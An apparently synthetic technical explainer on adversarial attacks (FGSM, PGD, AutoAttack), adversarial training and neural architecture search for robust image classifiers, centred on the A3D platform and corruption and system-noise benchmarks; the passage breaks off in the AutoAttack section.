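# Searching jointly for robust image classifiers and stronger adversarial attacks

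## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and architecture search

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, which apply a long series of simple operations to the picture. These operations use numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. Someone who knows a network's weights can often make it return a wrong label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an adversarial attack.

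Engineers who want a network that resists adversarial attacks must choose a design for it and an attack to test it with. They have mostly relied on expert judgement and trial and error for both. Researchers have since begun to use optimisers to make each choice, and *A3D* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes a platform that runs the two searches together and feeds the result of each into the other.

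### Finding an adversarial example

An attack needs a limit, because an unlimited attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. The usual limit is the perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attack may make. A norm measures the size of a change by summarizing the changes in individual pixel values as one number. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

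The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values (red, green and blue for each pixel), each between 0 and 1. Changing only one of them from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest ℓ∞ norm possible. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255, which is eight steps on the whole-number scale from 0 to 255 used in image files, gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74.

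Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises the network's loss L, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a very cheap way to do this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). With x for the picture, y for its true label and θ for the weights, the attack makes a single move:

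$$x_{adv} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply. FGSM keeps only the direction. Under an ℓ∞ limit a full-size change to one value leaves the allowance for the others untouched, so the best move on a loss that behaves like a straight line is to shift every value by the whole of ε. (A later variant keeps the gradient's actual size, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.)

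Suppose the budget is 8/255 and one pixel's red value is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale. FGSM changes this value to 128 if the gradient there is positive and to 112 if it is negative, and it updates all the other values in the image at the same time. A value of 250 with a positive gradient would go to 258, so the clip operation brings it back to 255, the maximum.

Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such small shifts do so much damage. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who pushes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this increase grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and an ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 9.6. Random pushes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move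 it by less than 0.2. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them. In support, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time, gave to a photograph, using an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's own rescaling. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, still call the exact cause unknown.

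FGSM relies on the gradient at the original picture for the whole length of its move, and the loss of a deep network can bend a good deal within that distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here η is the step size, S is the set of allowed changes, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and started each run from a random point inside the budget. For the red value of 120, the budget allows 112 to 128. If a run starts at 120 and the gradient stays positive for five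 steps, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and the projection undoes the fifth step. If the sign then flips, the last two steps take it down to 124, whereas FGSM would have left it at 128.

### Adversarial training and the meaning of robust accuracy

The obvious remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate of one kind of network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on pictures with every pixel randomly shifted up or down helped very little, leaving the error rate on FGSM examples at 86.2%.

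Mądry and colleagues gave this procedure, adversarial training, its general form as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to each picture that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. In practice, for each batch of pictures, PGD builds adversarial examples against the current weights, and the optimiser then updates the weights on those examples as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for a real network, where the justification is instead that Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily when they used the update.

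Adversarial training depends heavily on the quality of the inner attack. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at large budgets learned the narrow pattern of FGSM's own examples and showed no robustness to PGD. A better inner attack takes more computation. Training with seven PGD steps requires roughly eight passes through the network for every one in standard training, which uses only ordinary images. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy (accuracy on unchanged test images). Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Brooks and colleagues nonetheless describe adversarial training as the standard way to make classifiers robust.

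Researchers usually report the outcome as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after a named attack. This is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the share of images on which no allowed change produces a wrong label, because an attack tries only some of the allowed changes and may miss one that would have worked. Sun and colleagues write that attacks supply a "lower bound of prediction", which would be right only for an attack that always finds the worst case. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that the worst-case change cannot be computed efficiently in typical settings, so an imperfect attack has to stand in for it.

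The results Mądry and colleagues reported for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, show how large the problem is.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a standard-trained copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network, and even 45.8% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist. AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks that has become the usual reference test, lowers the bound further on many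 networks, but its result is still only an upper bound.

### Architecture search as two nested problems

Adversarial training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that, once the set of allowed changes to an image is fixed, the lowest attainable adversarial loss depends entirely on the architecture. Some of their small networks assigned every image to the same class when trained against PGD, although standard training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. Making the networks larger lowered the adversarial loss. Size is only one property of an architecture, so the natural next step is to search systematically for better architectures.

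Neural architecture search (NAS) automatically chooses a network's operations and connections. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2022) follows earlier surveys in dividing it into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures that the method may pick from, which can number from a few thousand to more than 10²⁰. The search strategy decides which candidates to look at, for instance by mutating the best ones so far. The performance estimate is a quick prediction of how good a candidate would be after full training. Without a quick estimate, the search takes an enormous amount of compute, since each candidate needs its own training run. Two early searches for image classifiers took 2,000 and 3,150 GPU days (one GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day).

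Most formulations share the same mathematical core. Write α for the architecture and w for its weights, and split the labelled data into a training set and a validation set:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

Neural architecture search (NAS) is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (Shukla, Sinha and Hamid, 2026) illustrates this with a supply chain, in which a manufacturer sets a wholesale price knowing that the retailer will order whatever quantity maximises its own profit. In NAS, the architecture corresponds to the manufacturer's decision and the weights to the retailer's response. For any architecture α, training fits the weights to the training data, and the search must judge α by how well those weights perform on validation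 data. Adversarial training is also nested, but its inner problem maximises the loss that the outer problem minimises.

### DARTS and the supernet

The standard differentiable method is DARTS, short for Differentiable ARchiTecture Search, which Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, introduced. It searches for a small building block, the cell, and the final network consists of many copies of two cells, a normal one and a "reduction" one that shrinks the picture. A cell is a graph of seven nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image data. Two nodes are inputs, which take the outputs of the two previous cells. Four are intermediate nodes, each of which adds up what arrives from all earlier nodes, and the last node joins the four together as the cell's output. That makes 14 connections between the inputs and the intermediate nodes, and on each connection the search must choose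 one of eight operations:

- separable convolutions with a 3×3 or a 5×5 window, which filter each channel of the data separately before mixing the channels;
- dilated convolutions with a 3×3 or a 5×5 window, which space out the points they look at and so cover a larger area;
- 3×3 max pooling and 3×3 average pooling, which replace each value with the largest or the average of its neighbours;
- a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged;
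- "none", which removes the connection.

A choice from a list has no gradient. DARTS gets around this by running all eight operations on every connection and blending their outputs. Each operation o has a score α_o, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one:

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\, o(x)$$

All the scores start at zero, so each operation begins with a share of 12.5%. If the score of one convolution increases to 1 while the others stay at zero, its share rises to 28% and each of the others drops to about 10%. The scores are continuous, so gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts weights.

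Solving the inner problem exactly would require training the network to completion before every small change to α. DARTS instead takes a single training step and uses the result as an approximation of w*(α). The search then alternates between updating the scores to reduce the validation loss after that simulated step and updating the weights to reduce the training loss.

A toy problem from Liu and colleagues, with one architecture parameter α and one weight w, shows why the imagined step matters. The training loss is (w − α)² and the validation loss is αw − 2α + 1. Training always sets w equal to α, so the validation loss becomes (α − 1)², which is lowest at α = 1. A search that treats w as fixed whenever it updates α sees the gradient w − 2 and settles at α = 2. If the search looks ahead one training step of size ξ, it settles at α = 2/(1 + 2ξ) instead, which is exactly 1 when ξ is one half.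 The two versions differ less on real networks. On CIFAR-10, the version with ξ = 0, which needs less computation, found cells with a 3.00% test error, against 2.76% for the version that looks ahead.

Keeping the validation data separate mattered more. When Liu and colleagues optimised scores and weights together on all the data, alternating between the two, the resulting cell had a 4.16% error, worse than the 3.29% from random search. They guessed that the scores had overfitted the training set.

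At the end of the search, DARTS has to return to a discrete network. For each intermediate node it keeps the two strongest incoming operations, taken from different earlier nodes and ignoring "none", which leaves eight connections per cell. It then discards the weights from the search, stacks more copies of the cells (20, against 8 during the search) and trains this larger network from scratch. The weak point is the removal of the other operations, because the final network may behave rather differently from the blend that the search optimised. If the winning operation has a 28% share, for example, the others supplied 72% of the blend's output. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy.

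The search took four GPU days, not counting the selection of the best of four runs or the final training, while earlier methods took thousands to reach similar accuracy. It is less clear how much the search strategy contributed, since random search over the same space reached 3.29% error. White and colleagues report that architectures in the DARTS space differ little in accuracy, and that sophisticated strategies may do only marginally better than the average randomly sampled architecture.

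The blended network in DARTS is an example of a supernet, one large network that contains every candidate architecture. The candidates share weights, so a given 3×3 convolution on a given connection has the same weights in every architecture that uses it. This saves compute because training compute grows with the number of operations in the supernet, not the number of architectures. A DARTS cell in the supernet has 14 × 8 = 112 operations, while there are 8¹⁴, or around four trillion, ways to pick one per connection. DARTS uses gradient descent on scores to search the supernet, but other methods train the supernet by updating one randomly sampled architecture at a time, then run an evolutionary or random search using the supernet's weights for each candidate.

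Borrowed weights are useful only if they rank the candidates in roughly the same order as training each one separately would. White and colleagues call this a key assumption and cite studies for and against it. Whether it holds depends on the search space, how the supernet is trained and the dataset, and they consider it hard to predict in a particular case.

### Two choices to automate

Attacks also have settings. PGD alone requires choosing the number of steps, their size, the starting point, the number of restarts and the loss to maximise, and an attacker can also run several different attacks in sequence. Sun and colleagues observe that an attack designed by hand may work well on one defended network and fail on another. Choosing the settings is therefore an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the configuration that leaves a given network with the lowest robust accuracy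 within an acceptable running time.

The older software toolkits CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) let researchers compare attacks and defences under common conditions, but they do not optimise the attack's configuration or the network's architecture. CleverHans provides ready-made attacks and adversarial training. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes its FGSM function, which takes ε as a parameter and returns the altered input. Foolbox offers a larger collection of attacks, and ART also covers object detection and speech recognition.

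Before A3D, separate lines of research searched for robust architectures and for stronger attacks. Sun and colleagues objected to this separation because an attack found on weak networks may do poorly against more robust architectures, and an architecture chosen for surviving a weak attack may fail against a stronger one.

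## How robustness is scored during a search

A search for a robust architecture needs a number that tells it which of two candidates is better. Sun and colleagues add such a number, R, to the ordinary search objective, and they fit the weights by adversarial training:

$$\min_\alpha \; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) + R(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w L^{adv}_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

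A3D can compute R in four ways. Three use altered test images: adversarial examples, images with natural noise such as blur or fog, and images with system noise, the small differences that appear when different software decodes and resizes the same file. The fourth is a smoothness measure computed from the network's derivatives.

### Accuracy under an attack

For adversarial noise the score is robust accuracy under a named attack A and a named budget ε. On n labelled validation pictures,

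$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i, y_i)) = y_i\big], \qquad \|A(x_i, y_i) - x_i\| \le \varepsilon$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the network f still returns the correct label and 0 otherwise. Accuracy only changes when some label flips, so it has no useful gradient, and a search that relies on gradient descent has to use the loss on the attacked pictures instead.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack and the budget used to measure it. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong et al., 2021) ran nine attacks at three budgets each on classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers included convolutional networks (CNNs), which slide small filters over the picture, and transformers, which cut the picture into patches and combine information from all of them. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, the transformer DeiT was more robust than the CNN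 ResNeXt, but at 2/255 the order reversed. The transformer ViT was more robust than the CNN ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM. Within the EfficientNet family, larger networks resisted PGD better under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits but worse under an ℓ∞ limit. A search that uses a single attack at a single budget could therefore prefer an architecture that it would reject under another reasonable attack or budget.

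Tang and colleagues partly address this with a worst-case score, which measures a network against several attacks together. Adding attacks can only lower the upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but it also multiplies the computation, which a search must repeat for every candidate.

### Accuracy on corrupted pictures

The usual tests for natural noise come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that imitate 15 kinds of damage to a picture:

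- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise;
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom;
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness;
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 kinds of corruption has five levels of severity, so ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images. Both include four extra corruptions for tuning, so some papers report averages over 19 kinds.

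Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale the errors by those of AlexNet, an early deep classifier. If E is the error rate of network f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common CNN, scores 76.7%, so it makes roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. The average conceals a wide spread, from 57% on brightness to 89% on frosted-glass blur.

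A network can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on clean images. Suppose AlexNet averages 70% error on some corruption and ResNet-50 averages 56%, which gives a corruption error of 80%. Their clean errors are 43.5% and 23.9%, so the corruption added 26.5 points to AlexNet's error and 32.1 points to ResNet-50's. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure this with relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. For this corruption it would be 121%. By that measure they found almost no progress between AlexNet and ResNet, although mCE had improved steadily. A search that minimises mCE may therefore find architectures that are more accurate on clean images but no more robust.

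The two benchmarks are also fixed and public. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on their corruptions, because the aim was to measure how networks handle unseen damage. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, added a set of more realistic corruptions in 2022, partly because existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C. According to the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), *LAION-C* argues that ImageNet-C is often no longer unfamiliar to models trained on images from across the web.

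Papers also score the same benchmark differently. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) reports average accuracy over 19 corruptions, without AlexNet scaling. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) warns that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. Such details can change rankings, as when RobustBench removed an unnecessary resize and crop from its ImageNet-C test and its top two entries changed places.

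### Accuracy under different decoders and resizing methods

For each small block of a picture, a JPEG file stores the rounded strengths of a set of wave patterns instead of pixel values. A decoder then adds the patterns back together. This step, the inverse discrete cosine transform, takes most of the decoding time, so some software libraries use a faster approximation. Two libraries can therefore return slightly different pixels for the same file.

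Resizing adds larger differences. If a row of four pixels with values 0, 255, 0 and 255 is shrunk to two, the nearest-neighbour method copies one old pixel for each new one, so it returns 0, 0 or 255, 255 depending on how the library rounds positions. A method that averages neighbours returns two mid-greys. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise*, show the same effect on a synthetic 6 by 6 pixel picture, which the Pillow library shrinks to solid black and OpenCV to solid white. They say system noise changes a pixel value by at most one step. That may be true of decoding, but their own example shows it is false for resizing.

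The effect matters because engineers often train a network with one library and deploy it on a device that uses another. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-S to measure the loss. It covers three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and six resizing methods (nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic, each from Pillow and from OpenCV). They vary either the decoder or the resizing method and keep the other at the Pillow setting. They store the resulting pixels as raw arrays because JPEG files would have to be decoded again.

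Decoders made little difference to networks that others had already trained. One ResNet-50 scored between 77.38% and 77.41% with all three. Resizing mattered more, with scores for the same network from 76.7% to 78.0%. The loss was larger for a ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues trained themselves on pictures resized with Pillow's bilinear method: it reached 76.6% on pictures prepared the same way and 72.1% on pictures resized with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of compressed networks, expresses such a loss as a share of the original accuracy:

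$$SNI = \frac{ACC - ACC_s}{ACC}$$

Here ACC_s is accuracy with decoder or resizing method s, and the loss of 4.5 points comes to 5.9%.

Benchmarks usually also report the standard deviation of accuracy across all the resizing methods. A low value means the network is stable, but not necessarily accurate. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 after adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Its standard deviation was 0.42 points, against 2.27 for the network with standard training, but its accuracy under the default method was 53.1%, against 75.6%. A search that minimised only the standard deviation would therefore select the less accurate network. Training can also remove much of the sensitivity to resizing without changing the architecture. When Wang and colleagues chose the resizing method at random during training, accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% on all six methods.

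### What RobustART found across the kinds of noise

In RobustART, Tang and colleagues ran all of these tests on the same networks. They covered 49 human-designed architectures, trained with the same data augmentation and for the same number of epochs, and about 1,200 smaller networks sampled from three supernets. The transformer ViTAE-S came first under AutoAttack, ResNeXt-101 on ImageNet-C and EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet-S. At similar sizes, CNNs generally did better on natural and system noise, and transformers did better under attack.

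The networks from the supernets are more relevant to architecture search. Larger ones did better on natural noise. They also did better under attack, except in the supernet of lightweight MobileNetV3 networks. Size had no apparent effect on system noise. Deepening a network's last stage made it more robust to attacks, while using larger input images made it less robust.

The results differ partly because the tests measure different things. PGD uses each network's own gradients to compute a new change for every picture. Natural noise, such as the fog in ImageNet-C, and system noise, such as the mismatch between Pillow and OpenCV, are the same whichever network is under test. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe accuracy on corruptions as average-case performance and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance. A network's ImageNet-C score is therefore no reason to expect any resistance to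 an attacker. In RobustART, a ViT-B/16 transformer had 66.7% clean accuracy after standard training and scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C (100 minus its mCE), but its worst-case score at the largest attack budgets was 0.0%.

### Smoothness measures

Smoothness measures come from the idea that a network whose output changes slowly around a picture should be hard to fool there. The simplest case is a linear network. Call the score of the correct label minus the highest other score the margin. The network returns the correct label while the margin is positive. Suppose the margin is 2 and the gradient of the margin has an ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries) of 100. Under an ℓ∞ budget ε, the attacker's best move is a single step like FGSM's, against the gradient of the margin, which lowers the margin by 100ε. The label flips when

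$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{100} = 0.02 \approx \frac{5}{255}$$

A network with the same margin and half the gradient would hold out until about 10/255.

Real networks have many outputs, so searches often use the input Jacobian, a table that holds the derivative of every output score z_c with respect to every pixel value x_d. The Frobenius norm reduces it to one number:

$$\|J(x)\|_F = \sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{d}\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_d}\right)^2}$$

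Sun and colleagues use the squared norm of the Jacobian J(x), the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input value. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, justify using the norm with a Taylor expansion. A small change δ in the input changes the output by roughly J(x)δ, so smaller entries in J(x) mean smaller changes in the output. On CIFAR-10 the table has 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 entries. Jung and colleagues estimate the norm from random projections, which takes much less computation than filling in the whole table, and average it over ten batches of 256 images. The calculation needs neither labels nor an attack.

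The approximation holds only near x, because it uses the slope at x and a deep network's slope can change within the budget. Suppose the margin is again 2, but the gradient's ℓ1 norm is only 10 at x. The linear calculation then predicts a flip at 0.2, or 51/255. If the norm jumps to 200 once the change exceeds 0.01, the margin falls to 1.9 over the first 0.01 and to zero after another 0.0095. The label actually flips at about 5/255, a tenth of the predicted distance. Jung and colleagues saw a milder version of this, where smoothness measures tracked robust accuracy well at small ε and poorly at larger ε.

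The Jacobian norm also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all output scores by ten multiplies the norm by ten, but the predicted labels and the points where they flip stay the same because the margin also grows tenfold. A search can therefore lower the norm by favouring architectures with smaller outputs, without improving robustness.

The Hessian adds information about how the slope changes. It contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values:

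$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta$$

Sun and colleagues use the Hessian's squared Frobenius norm, and Jung and colleagues use its largest eigenvalue, which is the strongest upward curvature in any direction. A small Hessian suggests that the slope at x is similar to the slope nearby, but the slope itself may still be large. For example, if the loss is the negative of the margin, the linear network above has a Hessian of zero, yet a change of about 5/255 flips its label.

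A Lipschitz constant bounds a function's slope over a whole region, whereas the Jacobian norm measures it at one point. A function has Lipschitz constant K on a region if its output never changes by more than K times the size of the change in its input. For the margin under an ℓ∞ budget, the smallest such K is the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the region. If K is 100 for all changes up to 8/255 and the margin is 2, no change smaller than 0.02 can flip the label. Neither an attack nor the Jacobian norm can guarantee this.

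K is hard to find. Multiplying together a bound for each layer gives an upper bound on K, but the product assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can at the same time. If the product were 10,000 when K was 100, the guarantee would shrink from 5/255 to 0.05/255, too small to be useful. A search can still try to lower the bound, and Jung and colleagues cite one method that constrains the supernet's weights to do so.

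The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates K by sampling instead. It computes the gradient of the margin at many random points around the picture, keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch of points, and fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima. The upper end of the fitted distribution is the estimate of K. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the radius of the sampled region. It estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without running an attack. The estimate is not a guarantee, because random points can miss a small region where the margin changes steeply. Gradient masking, where a network gives useless gradients although adversarial examples exist, can make the sampled norms small and the score far too high.

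### Three ways into the search loss

Random search and evolutionary search can use any of these scores directly, since they only compare finished candidates. A differentiable search such as DARTS needs a loss with a gradient, and Sun and colleagues use a different form of the loss for each type of score.

For adversarial noise they add the loss on attacked validation pictures:

$$L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha; D_{val}) + \gamma\, L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha; D_{adv})$$

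The coefficient γ sets the balance between clean and robust performance. The attacked set D_adv depends on the network, so the search has to build new adversarial examples as the weights and the architecture scores change. This adds the same kind of extra computation as adversarial training.

Natural and system noise do not depend on the network, so Sun and colleagues prepare the altered pictures once and mix them into the validation set:

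$$L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha; D_{mix\_val})$$

They set the share of noisy pictures to 0.5. If this means half the set, clean and noisy pictures count equally, as clean and attacked pictures do with γ = 1. The method takes little compute, but it goes against the purpose of the corruption benchmarks, because the search chooses an architecture using the same kinds of damage later used to test it. The weights may be fitted to the noisy pictures too. The equations put these pictures in the validation loss, which guides the architecture, but the paper's pseudocode puts them in the training loss, which guides the weights.

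For smoothness measures the addition is a penalty:

$$L(w^*(\alpha), \alpha; D_{val}) + \gamma\, R_J(w^*(\alpha), \alpha, x)$$

where R_J is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. Sun and colleagues set γ to 1 throughout, but the value has no fixed meaning here. Clean and adversarial losses share a unit, and a squared derivative norm does not. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3. If its squared Jacobian norm were 50, the penalty would swamp the loss, and if it were 0.01 the search would hardly notice the penalty.

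### Whether adversarial training helps on corrupted pictures

Most searches for robust architectures train their candidates adversarially, which can also change the candidates' scores on natural noise. Tang and colleagues found that on ImageNet the effect depends on the type of network. Adversarial training cut the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 57.8% and lowered the scores of CNNs on ImageNet-C. Transformers lost less clean accuracy and improved slightly on ImageNet-C. With a "half" form of adversarial training, ViT-B/16 rose from 30.0 to 42.3 on ImageNet-C and also gained clean accuracy.

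The size and type of the budget also matter. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports that adversarial training with a well-chosen budget works better on corruptions than adding simple Gaussian noise to the training pictures, which can overfit to one noise strength. The CIFAR-10-C leaderboard of RobustBench points the same way for CNNs:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | Points lost |
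|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 73.5% | 21.3 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.3% | 76.4% | 8.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 90.9% | 84.9% | 6.0 |
| NoisyMix (augmentation and added noise) | WideResNet-28-4 | 96.7% | 92.8% | 3.9 |

The adversarially trained networks in the table are much larger than the one with standard training, so the three-point advantage of the ℓ∞ version may come partly from size. Its accuracy also drops less from clean to corrupted pictures partly because it is lower on clean ones. The advantage of the ℓ2 version is harder to explain in these ways, but methods designed for corruptions do considerably better than either version.

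Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 compares adversarially trained networks only with each other, so it adds less than one might expect. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports gains on CIFAR-10-C at every severity, but only over other adversarial training methods. *Generalist++* (2025) tests only at the highest severity, where ordinary adversarial training gave a large WideResNet 74.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 42.1% on CIFAR-100-C, the equivalent set with 100 classes. A version that also trained on clean pictures reached 76.3% and 46.4%. For a smaller ResNet-18, the two versions tied on CIFAR-10-C. These results suggest that training partly on clean pictures helps, which fits the result for ViT-B/16, but they don't show how either version compares with standard training.

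*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on traffic signs with snow and rain. Both standard and adversarial training did worse than methods that first learn a model of how weather changes a picture and then generate training examples from it. The strongest of these methods used an adversary that searched the learned model for the realistic snow and rain that hurt the classifier most, rather than searching for small pixel changes. The evidence covers one dataset and two corruptions.

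*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses "adversarial" for images with Gaussian blur or noise, so its results don't measure robustness to images chosen by an attacker. Fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy on new blurred images, with the largest gains from the heaviest blur, and left accuracy on clean ImageNet images almost unchanged.

The evidence on how adversarial training affects robustness to system noise is also mixed. Wang and colleagues found that it made CNNs more robust to changes in resizing method but not in decoder, while Tang and colleagues report that it made CNNs less robust to system noise overall.

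## Searching automatically for stronger attacks

A poor choice of loss function, step size, number of steps, restarts or order of attacks makes the attack miss adversarial examples, so the measured robust accuracy is always too high.

### How a poor setting inflates robust accuracy

The loss function can do the most damage. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. Write z_i for the network's raw score for class i (its logit) and p_i for the probability after the softmax function. PGD then follows the gradient

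$$\nabla_x CE = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms vanish. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2. The probabilities are 88% and 12%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying both logits by 100 doesn't change the label the network gives any picture, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But the difference between the logits is now 200, the probability of the wrong class is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero, and PGD stays where it started.

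Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found gradient masking in a defence that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Nearly all of the network's gradient entries were zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. An attack that maximised cross-entropy without this rescaling left 79.7% accuracy, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. A combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.2%.

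Step size matters too, and extra steps do not make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss tended to level off below what a better step-size rule reached. They also compared settings across 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.5% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by about four points, and replacing the fixed step with an adaptive rule lowered it by another one to two.

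### AutoAttack

The adaptive rule is Auto-PGD (APGD), and its only free setting is the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move, and halves the step when progress stalls. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement:

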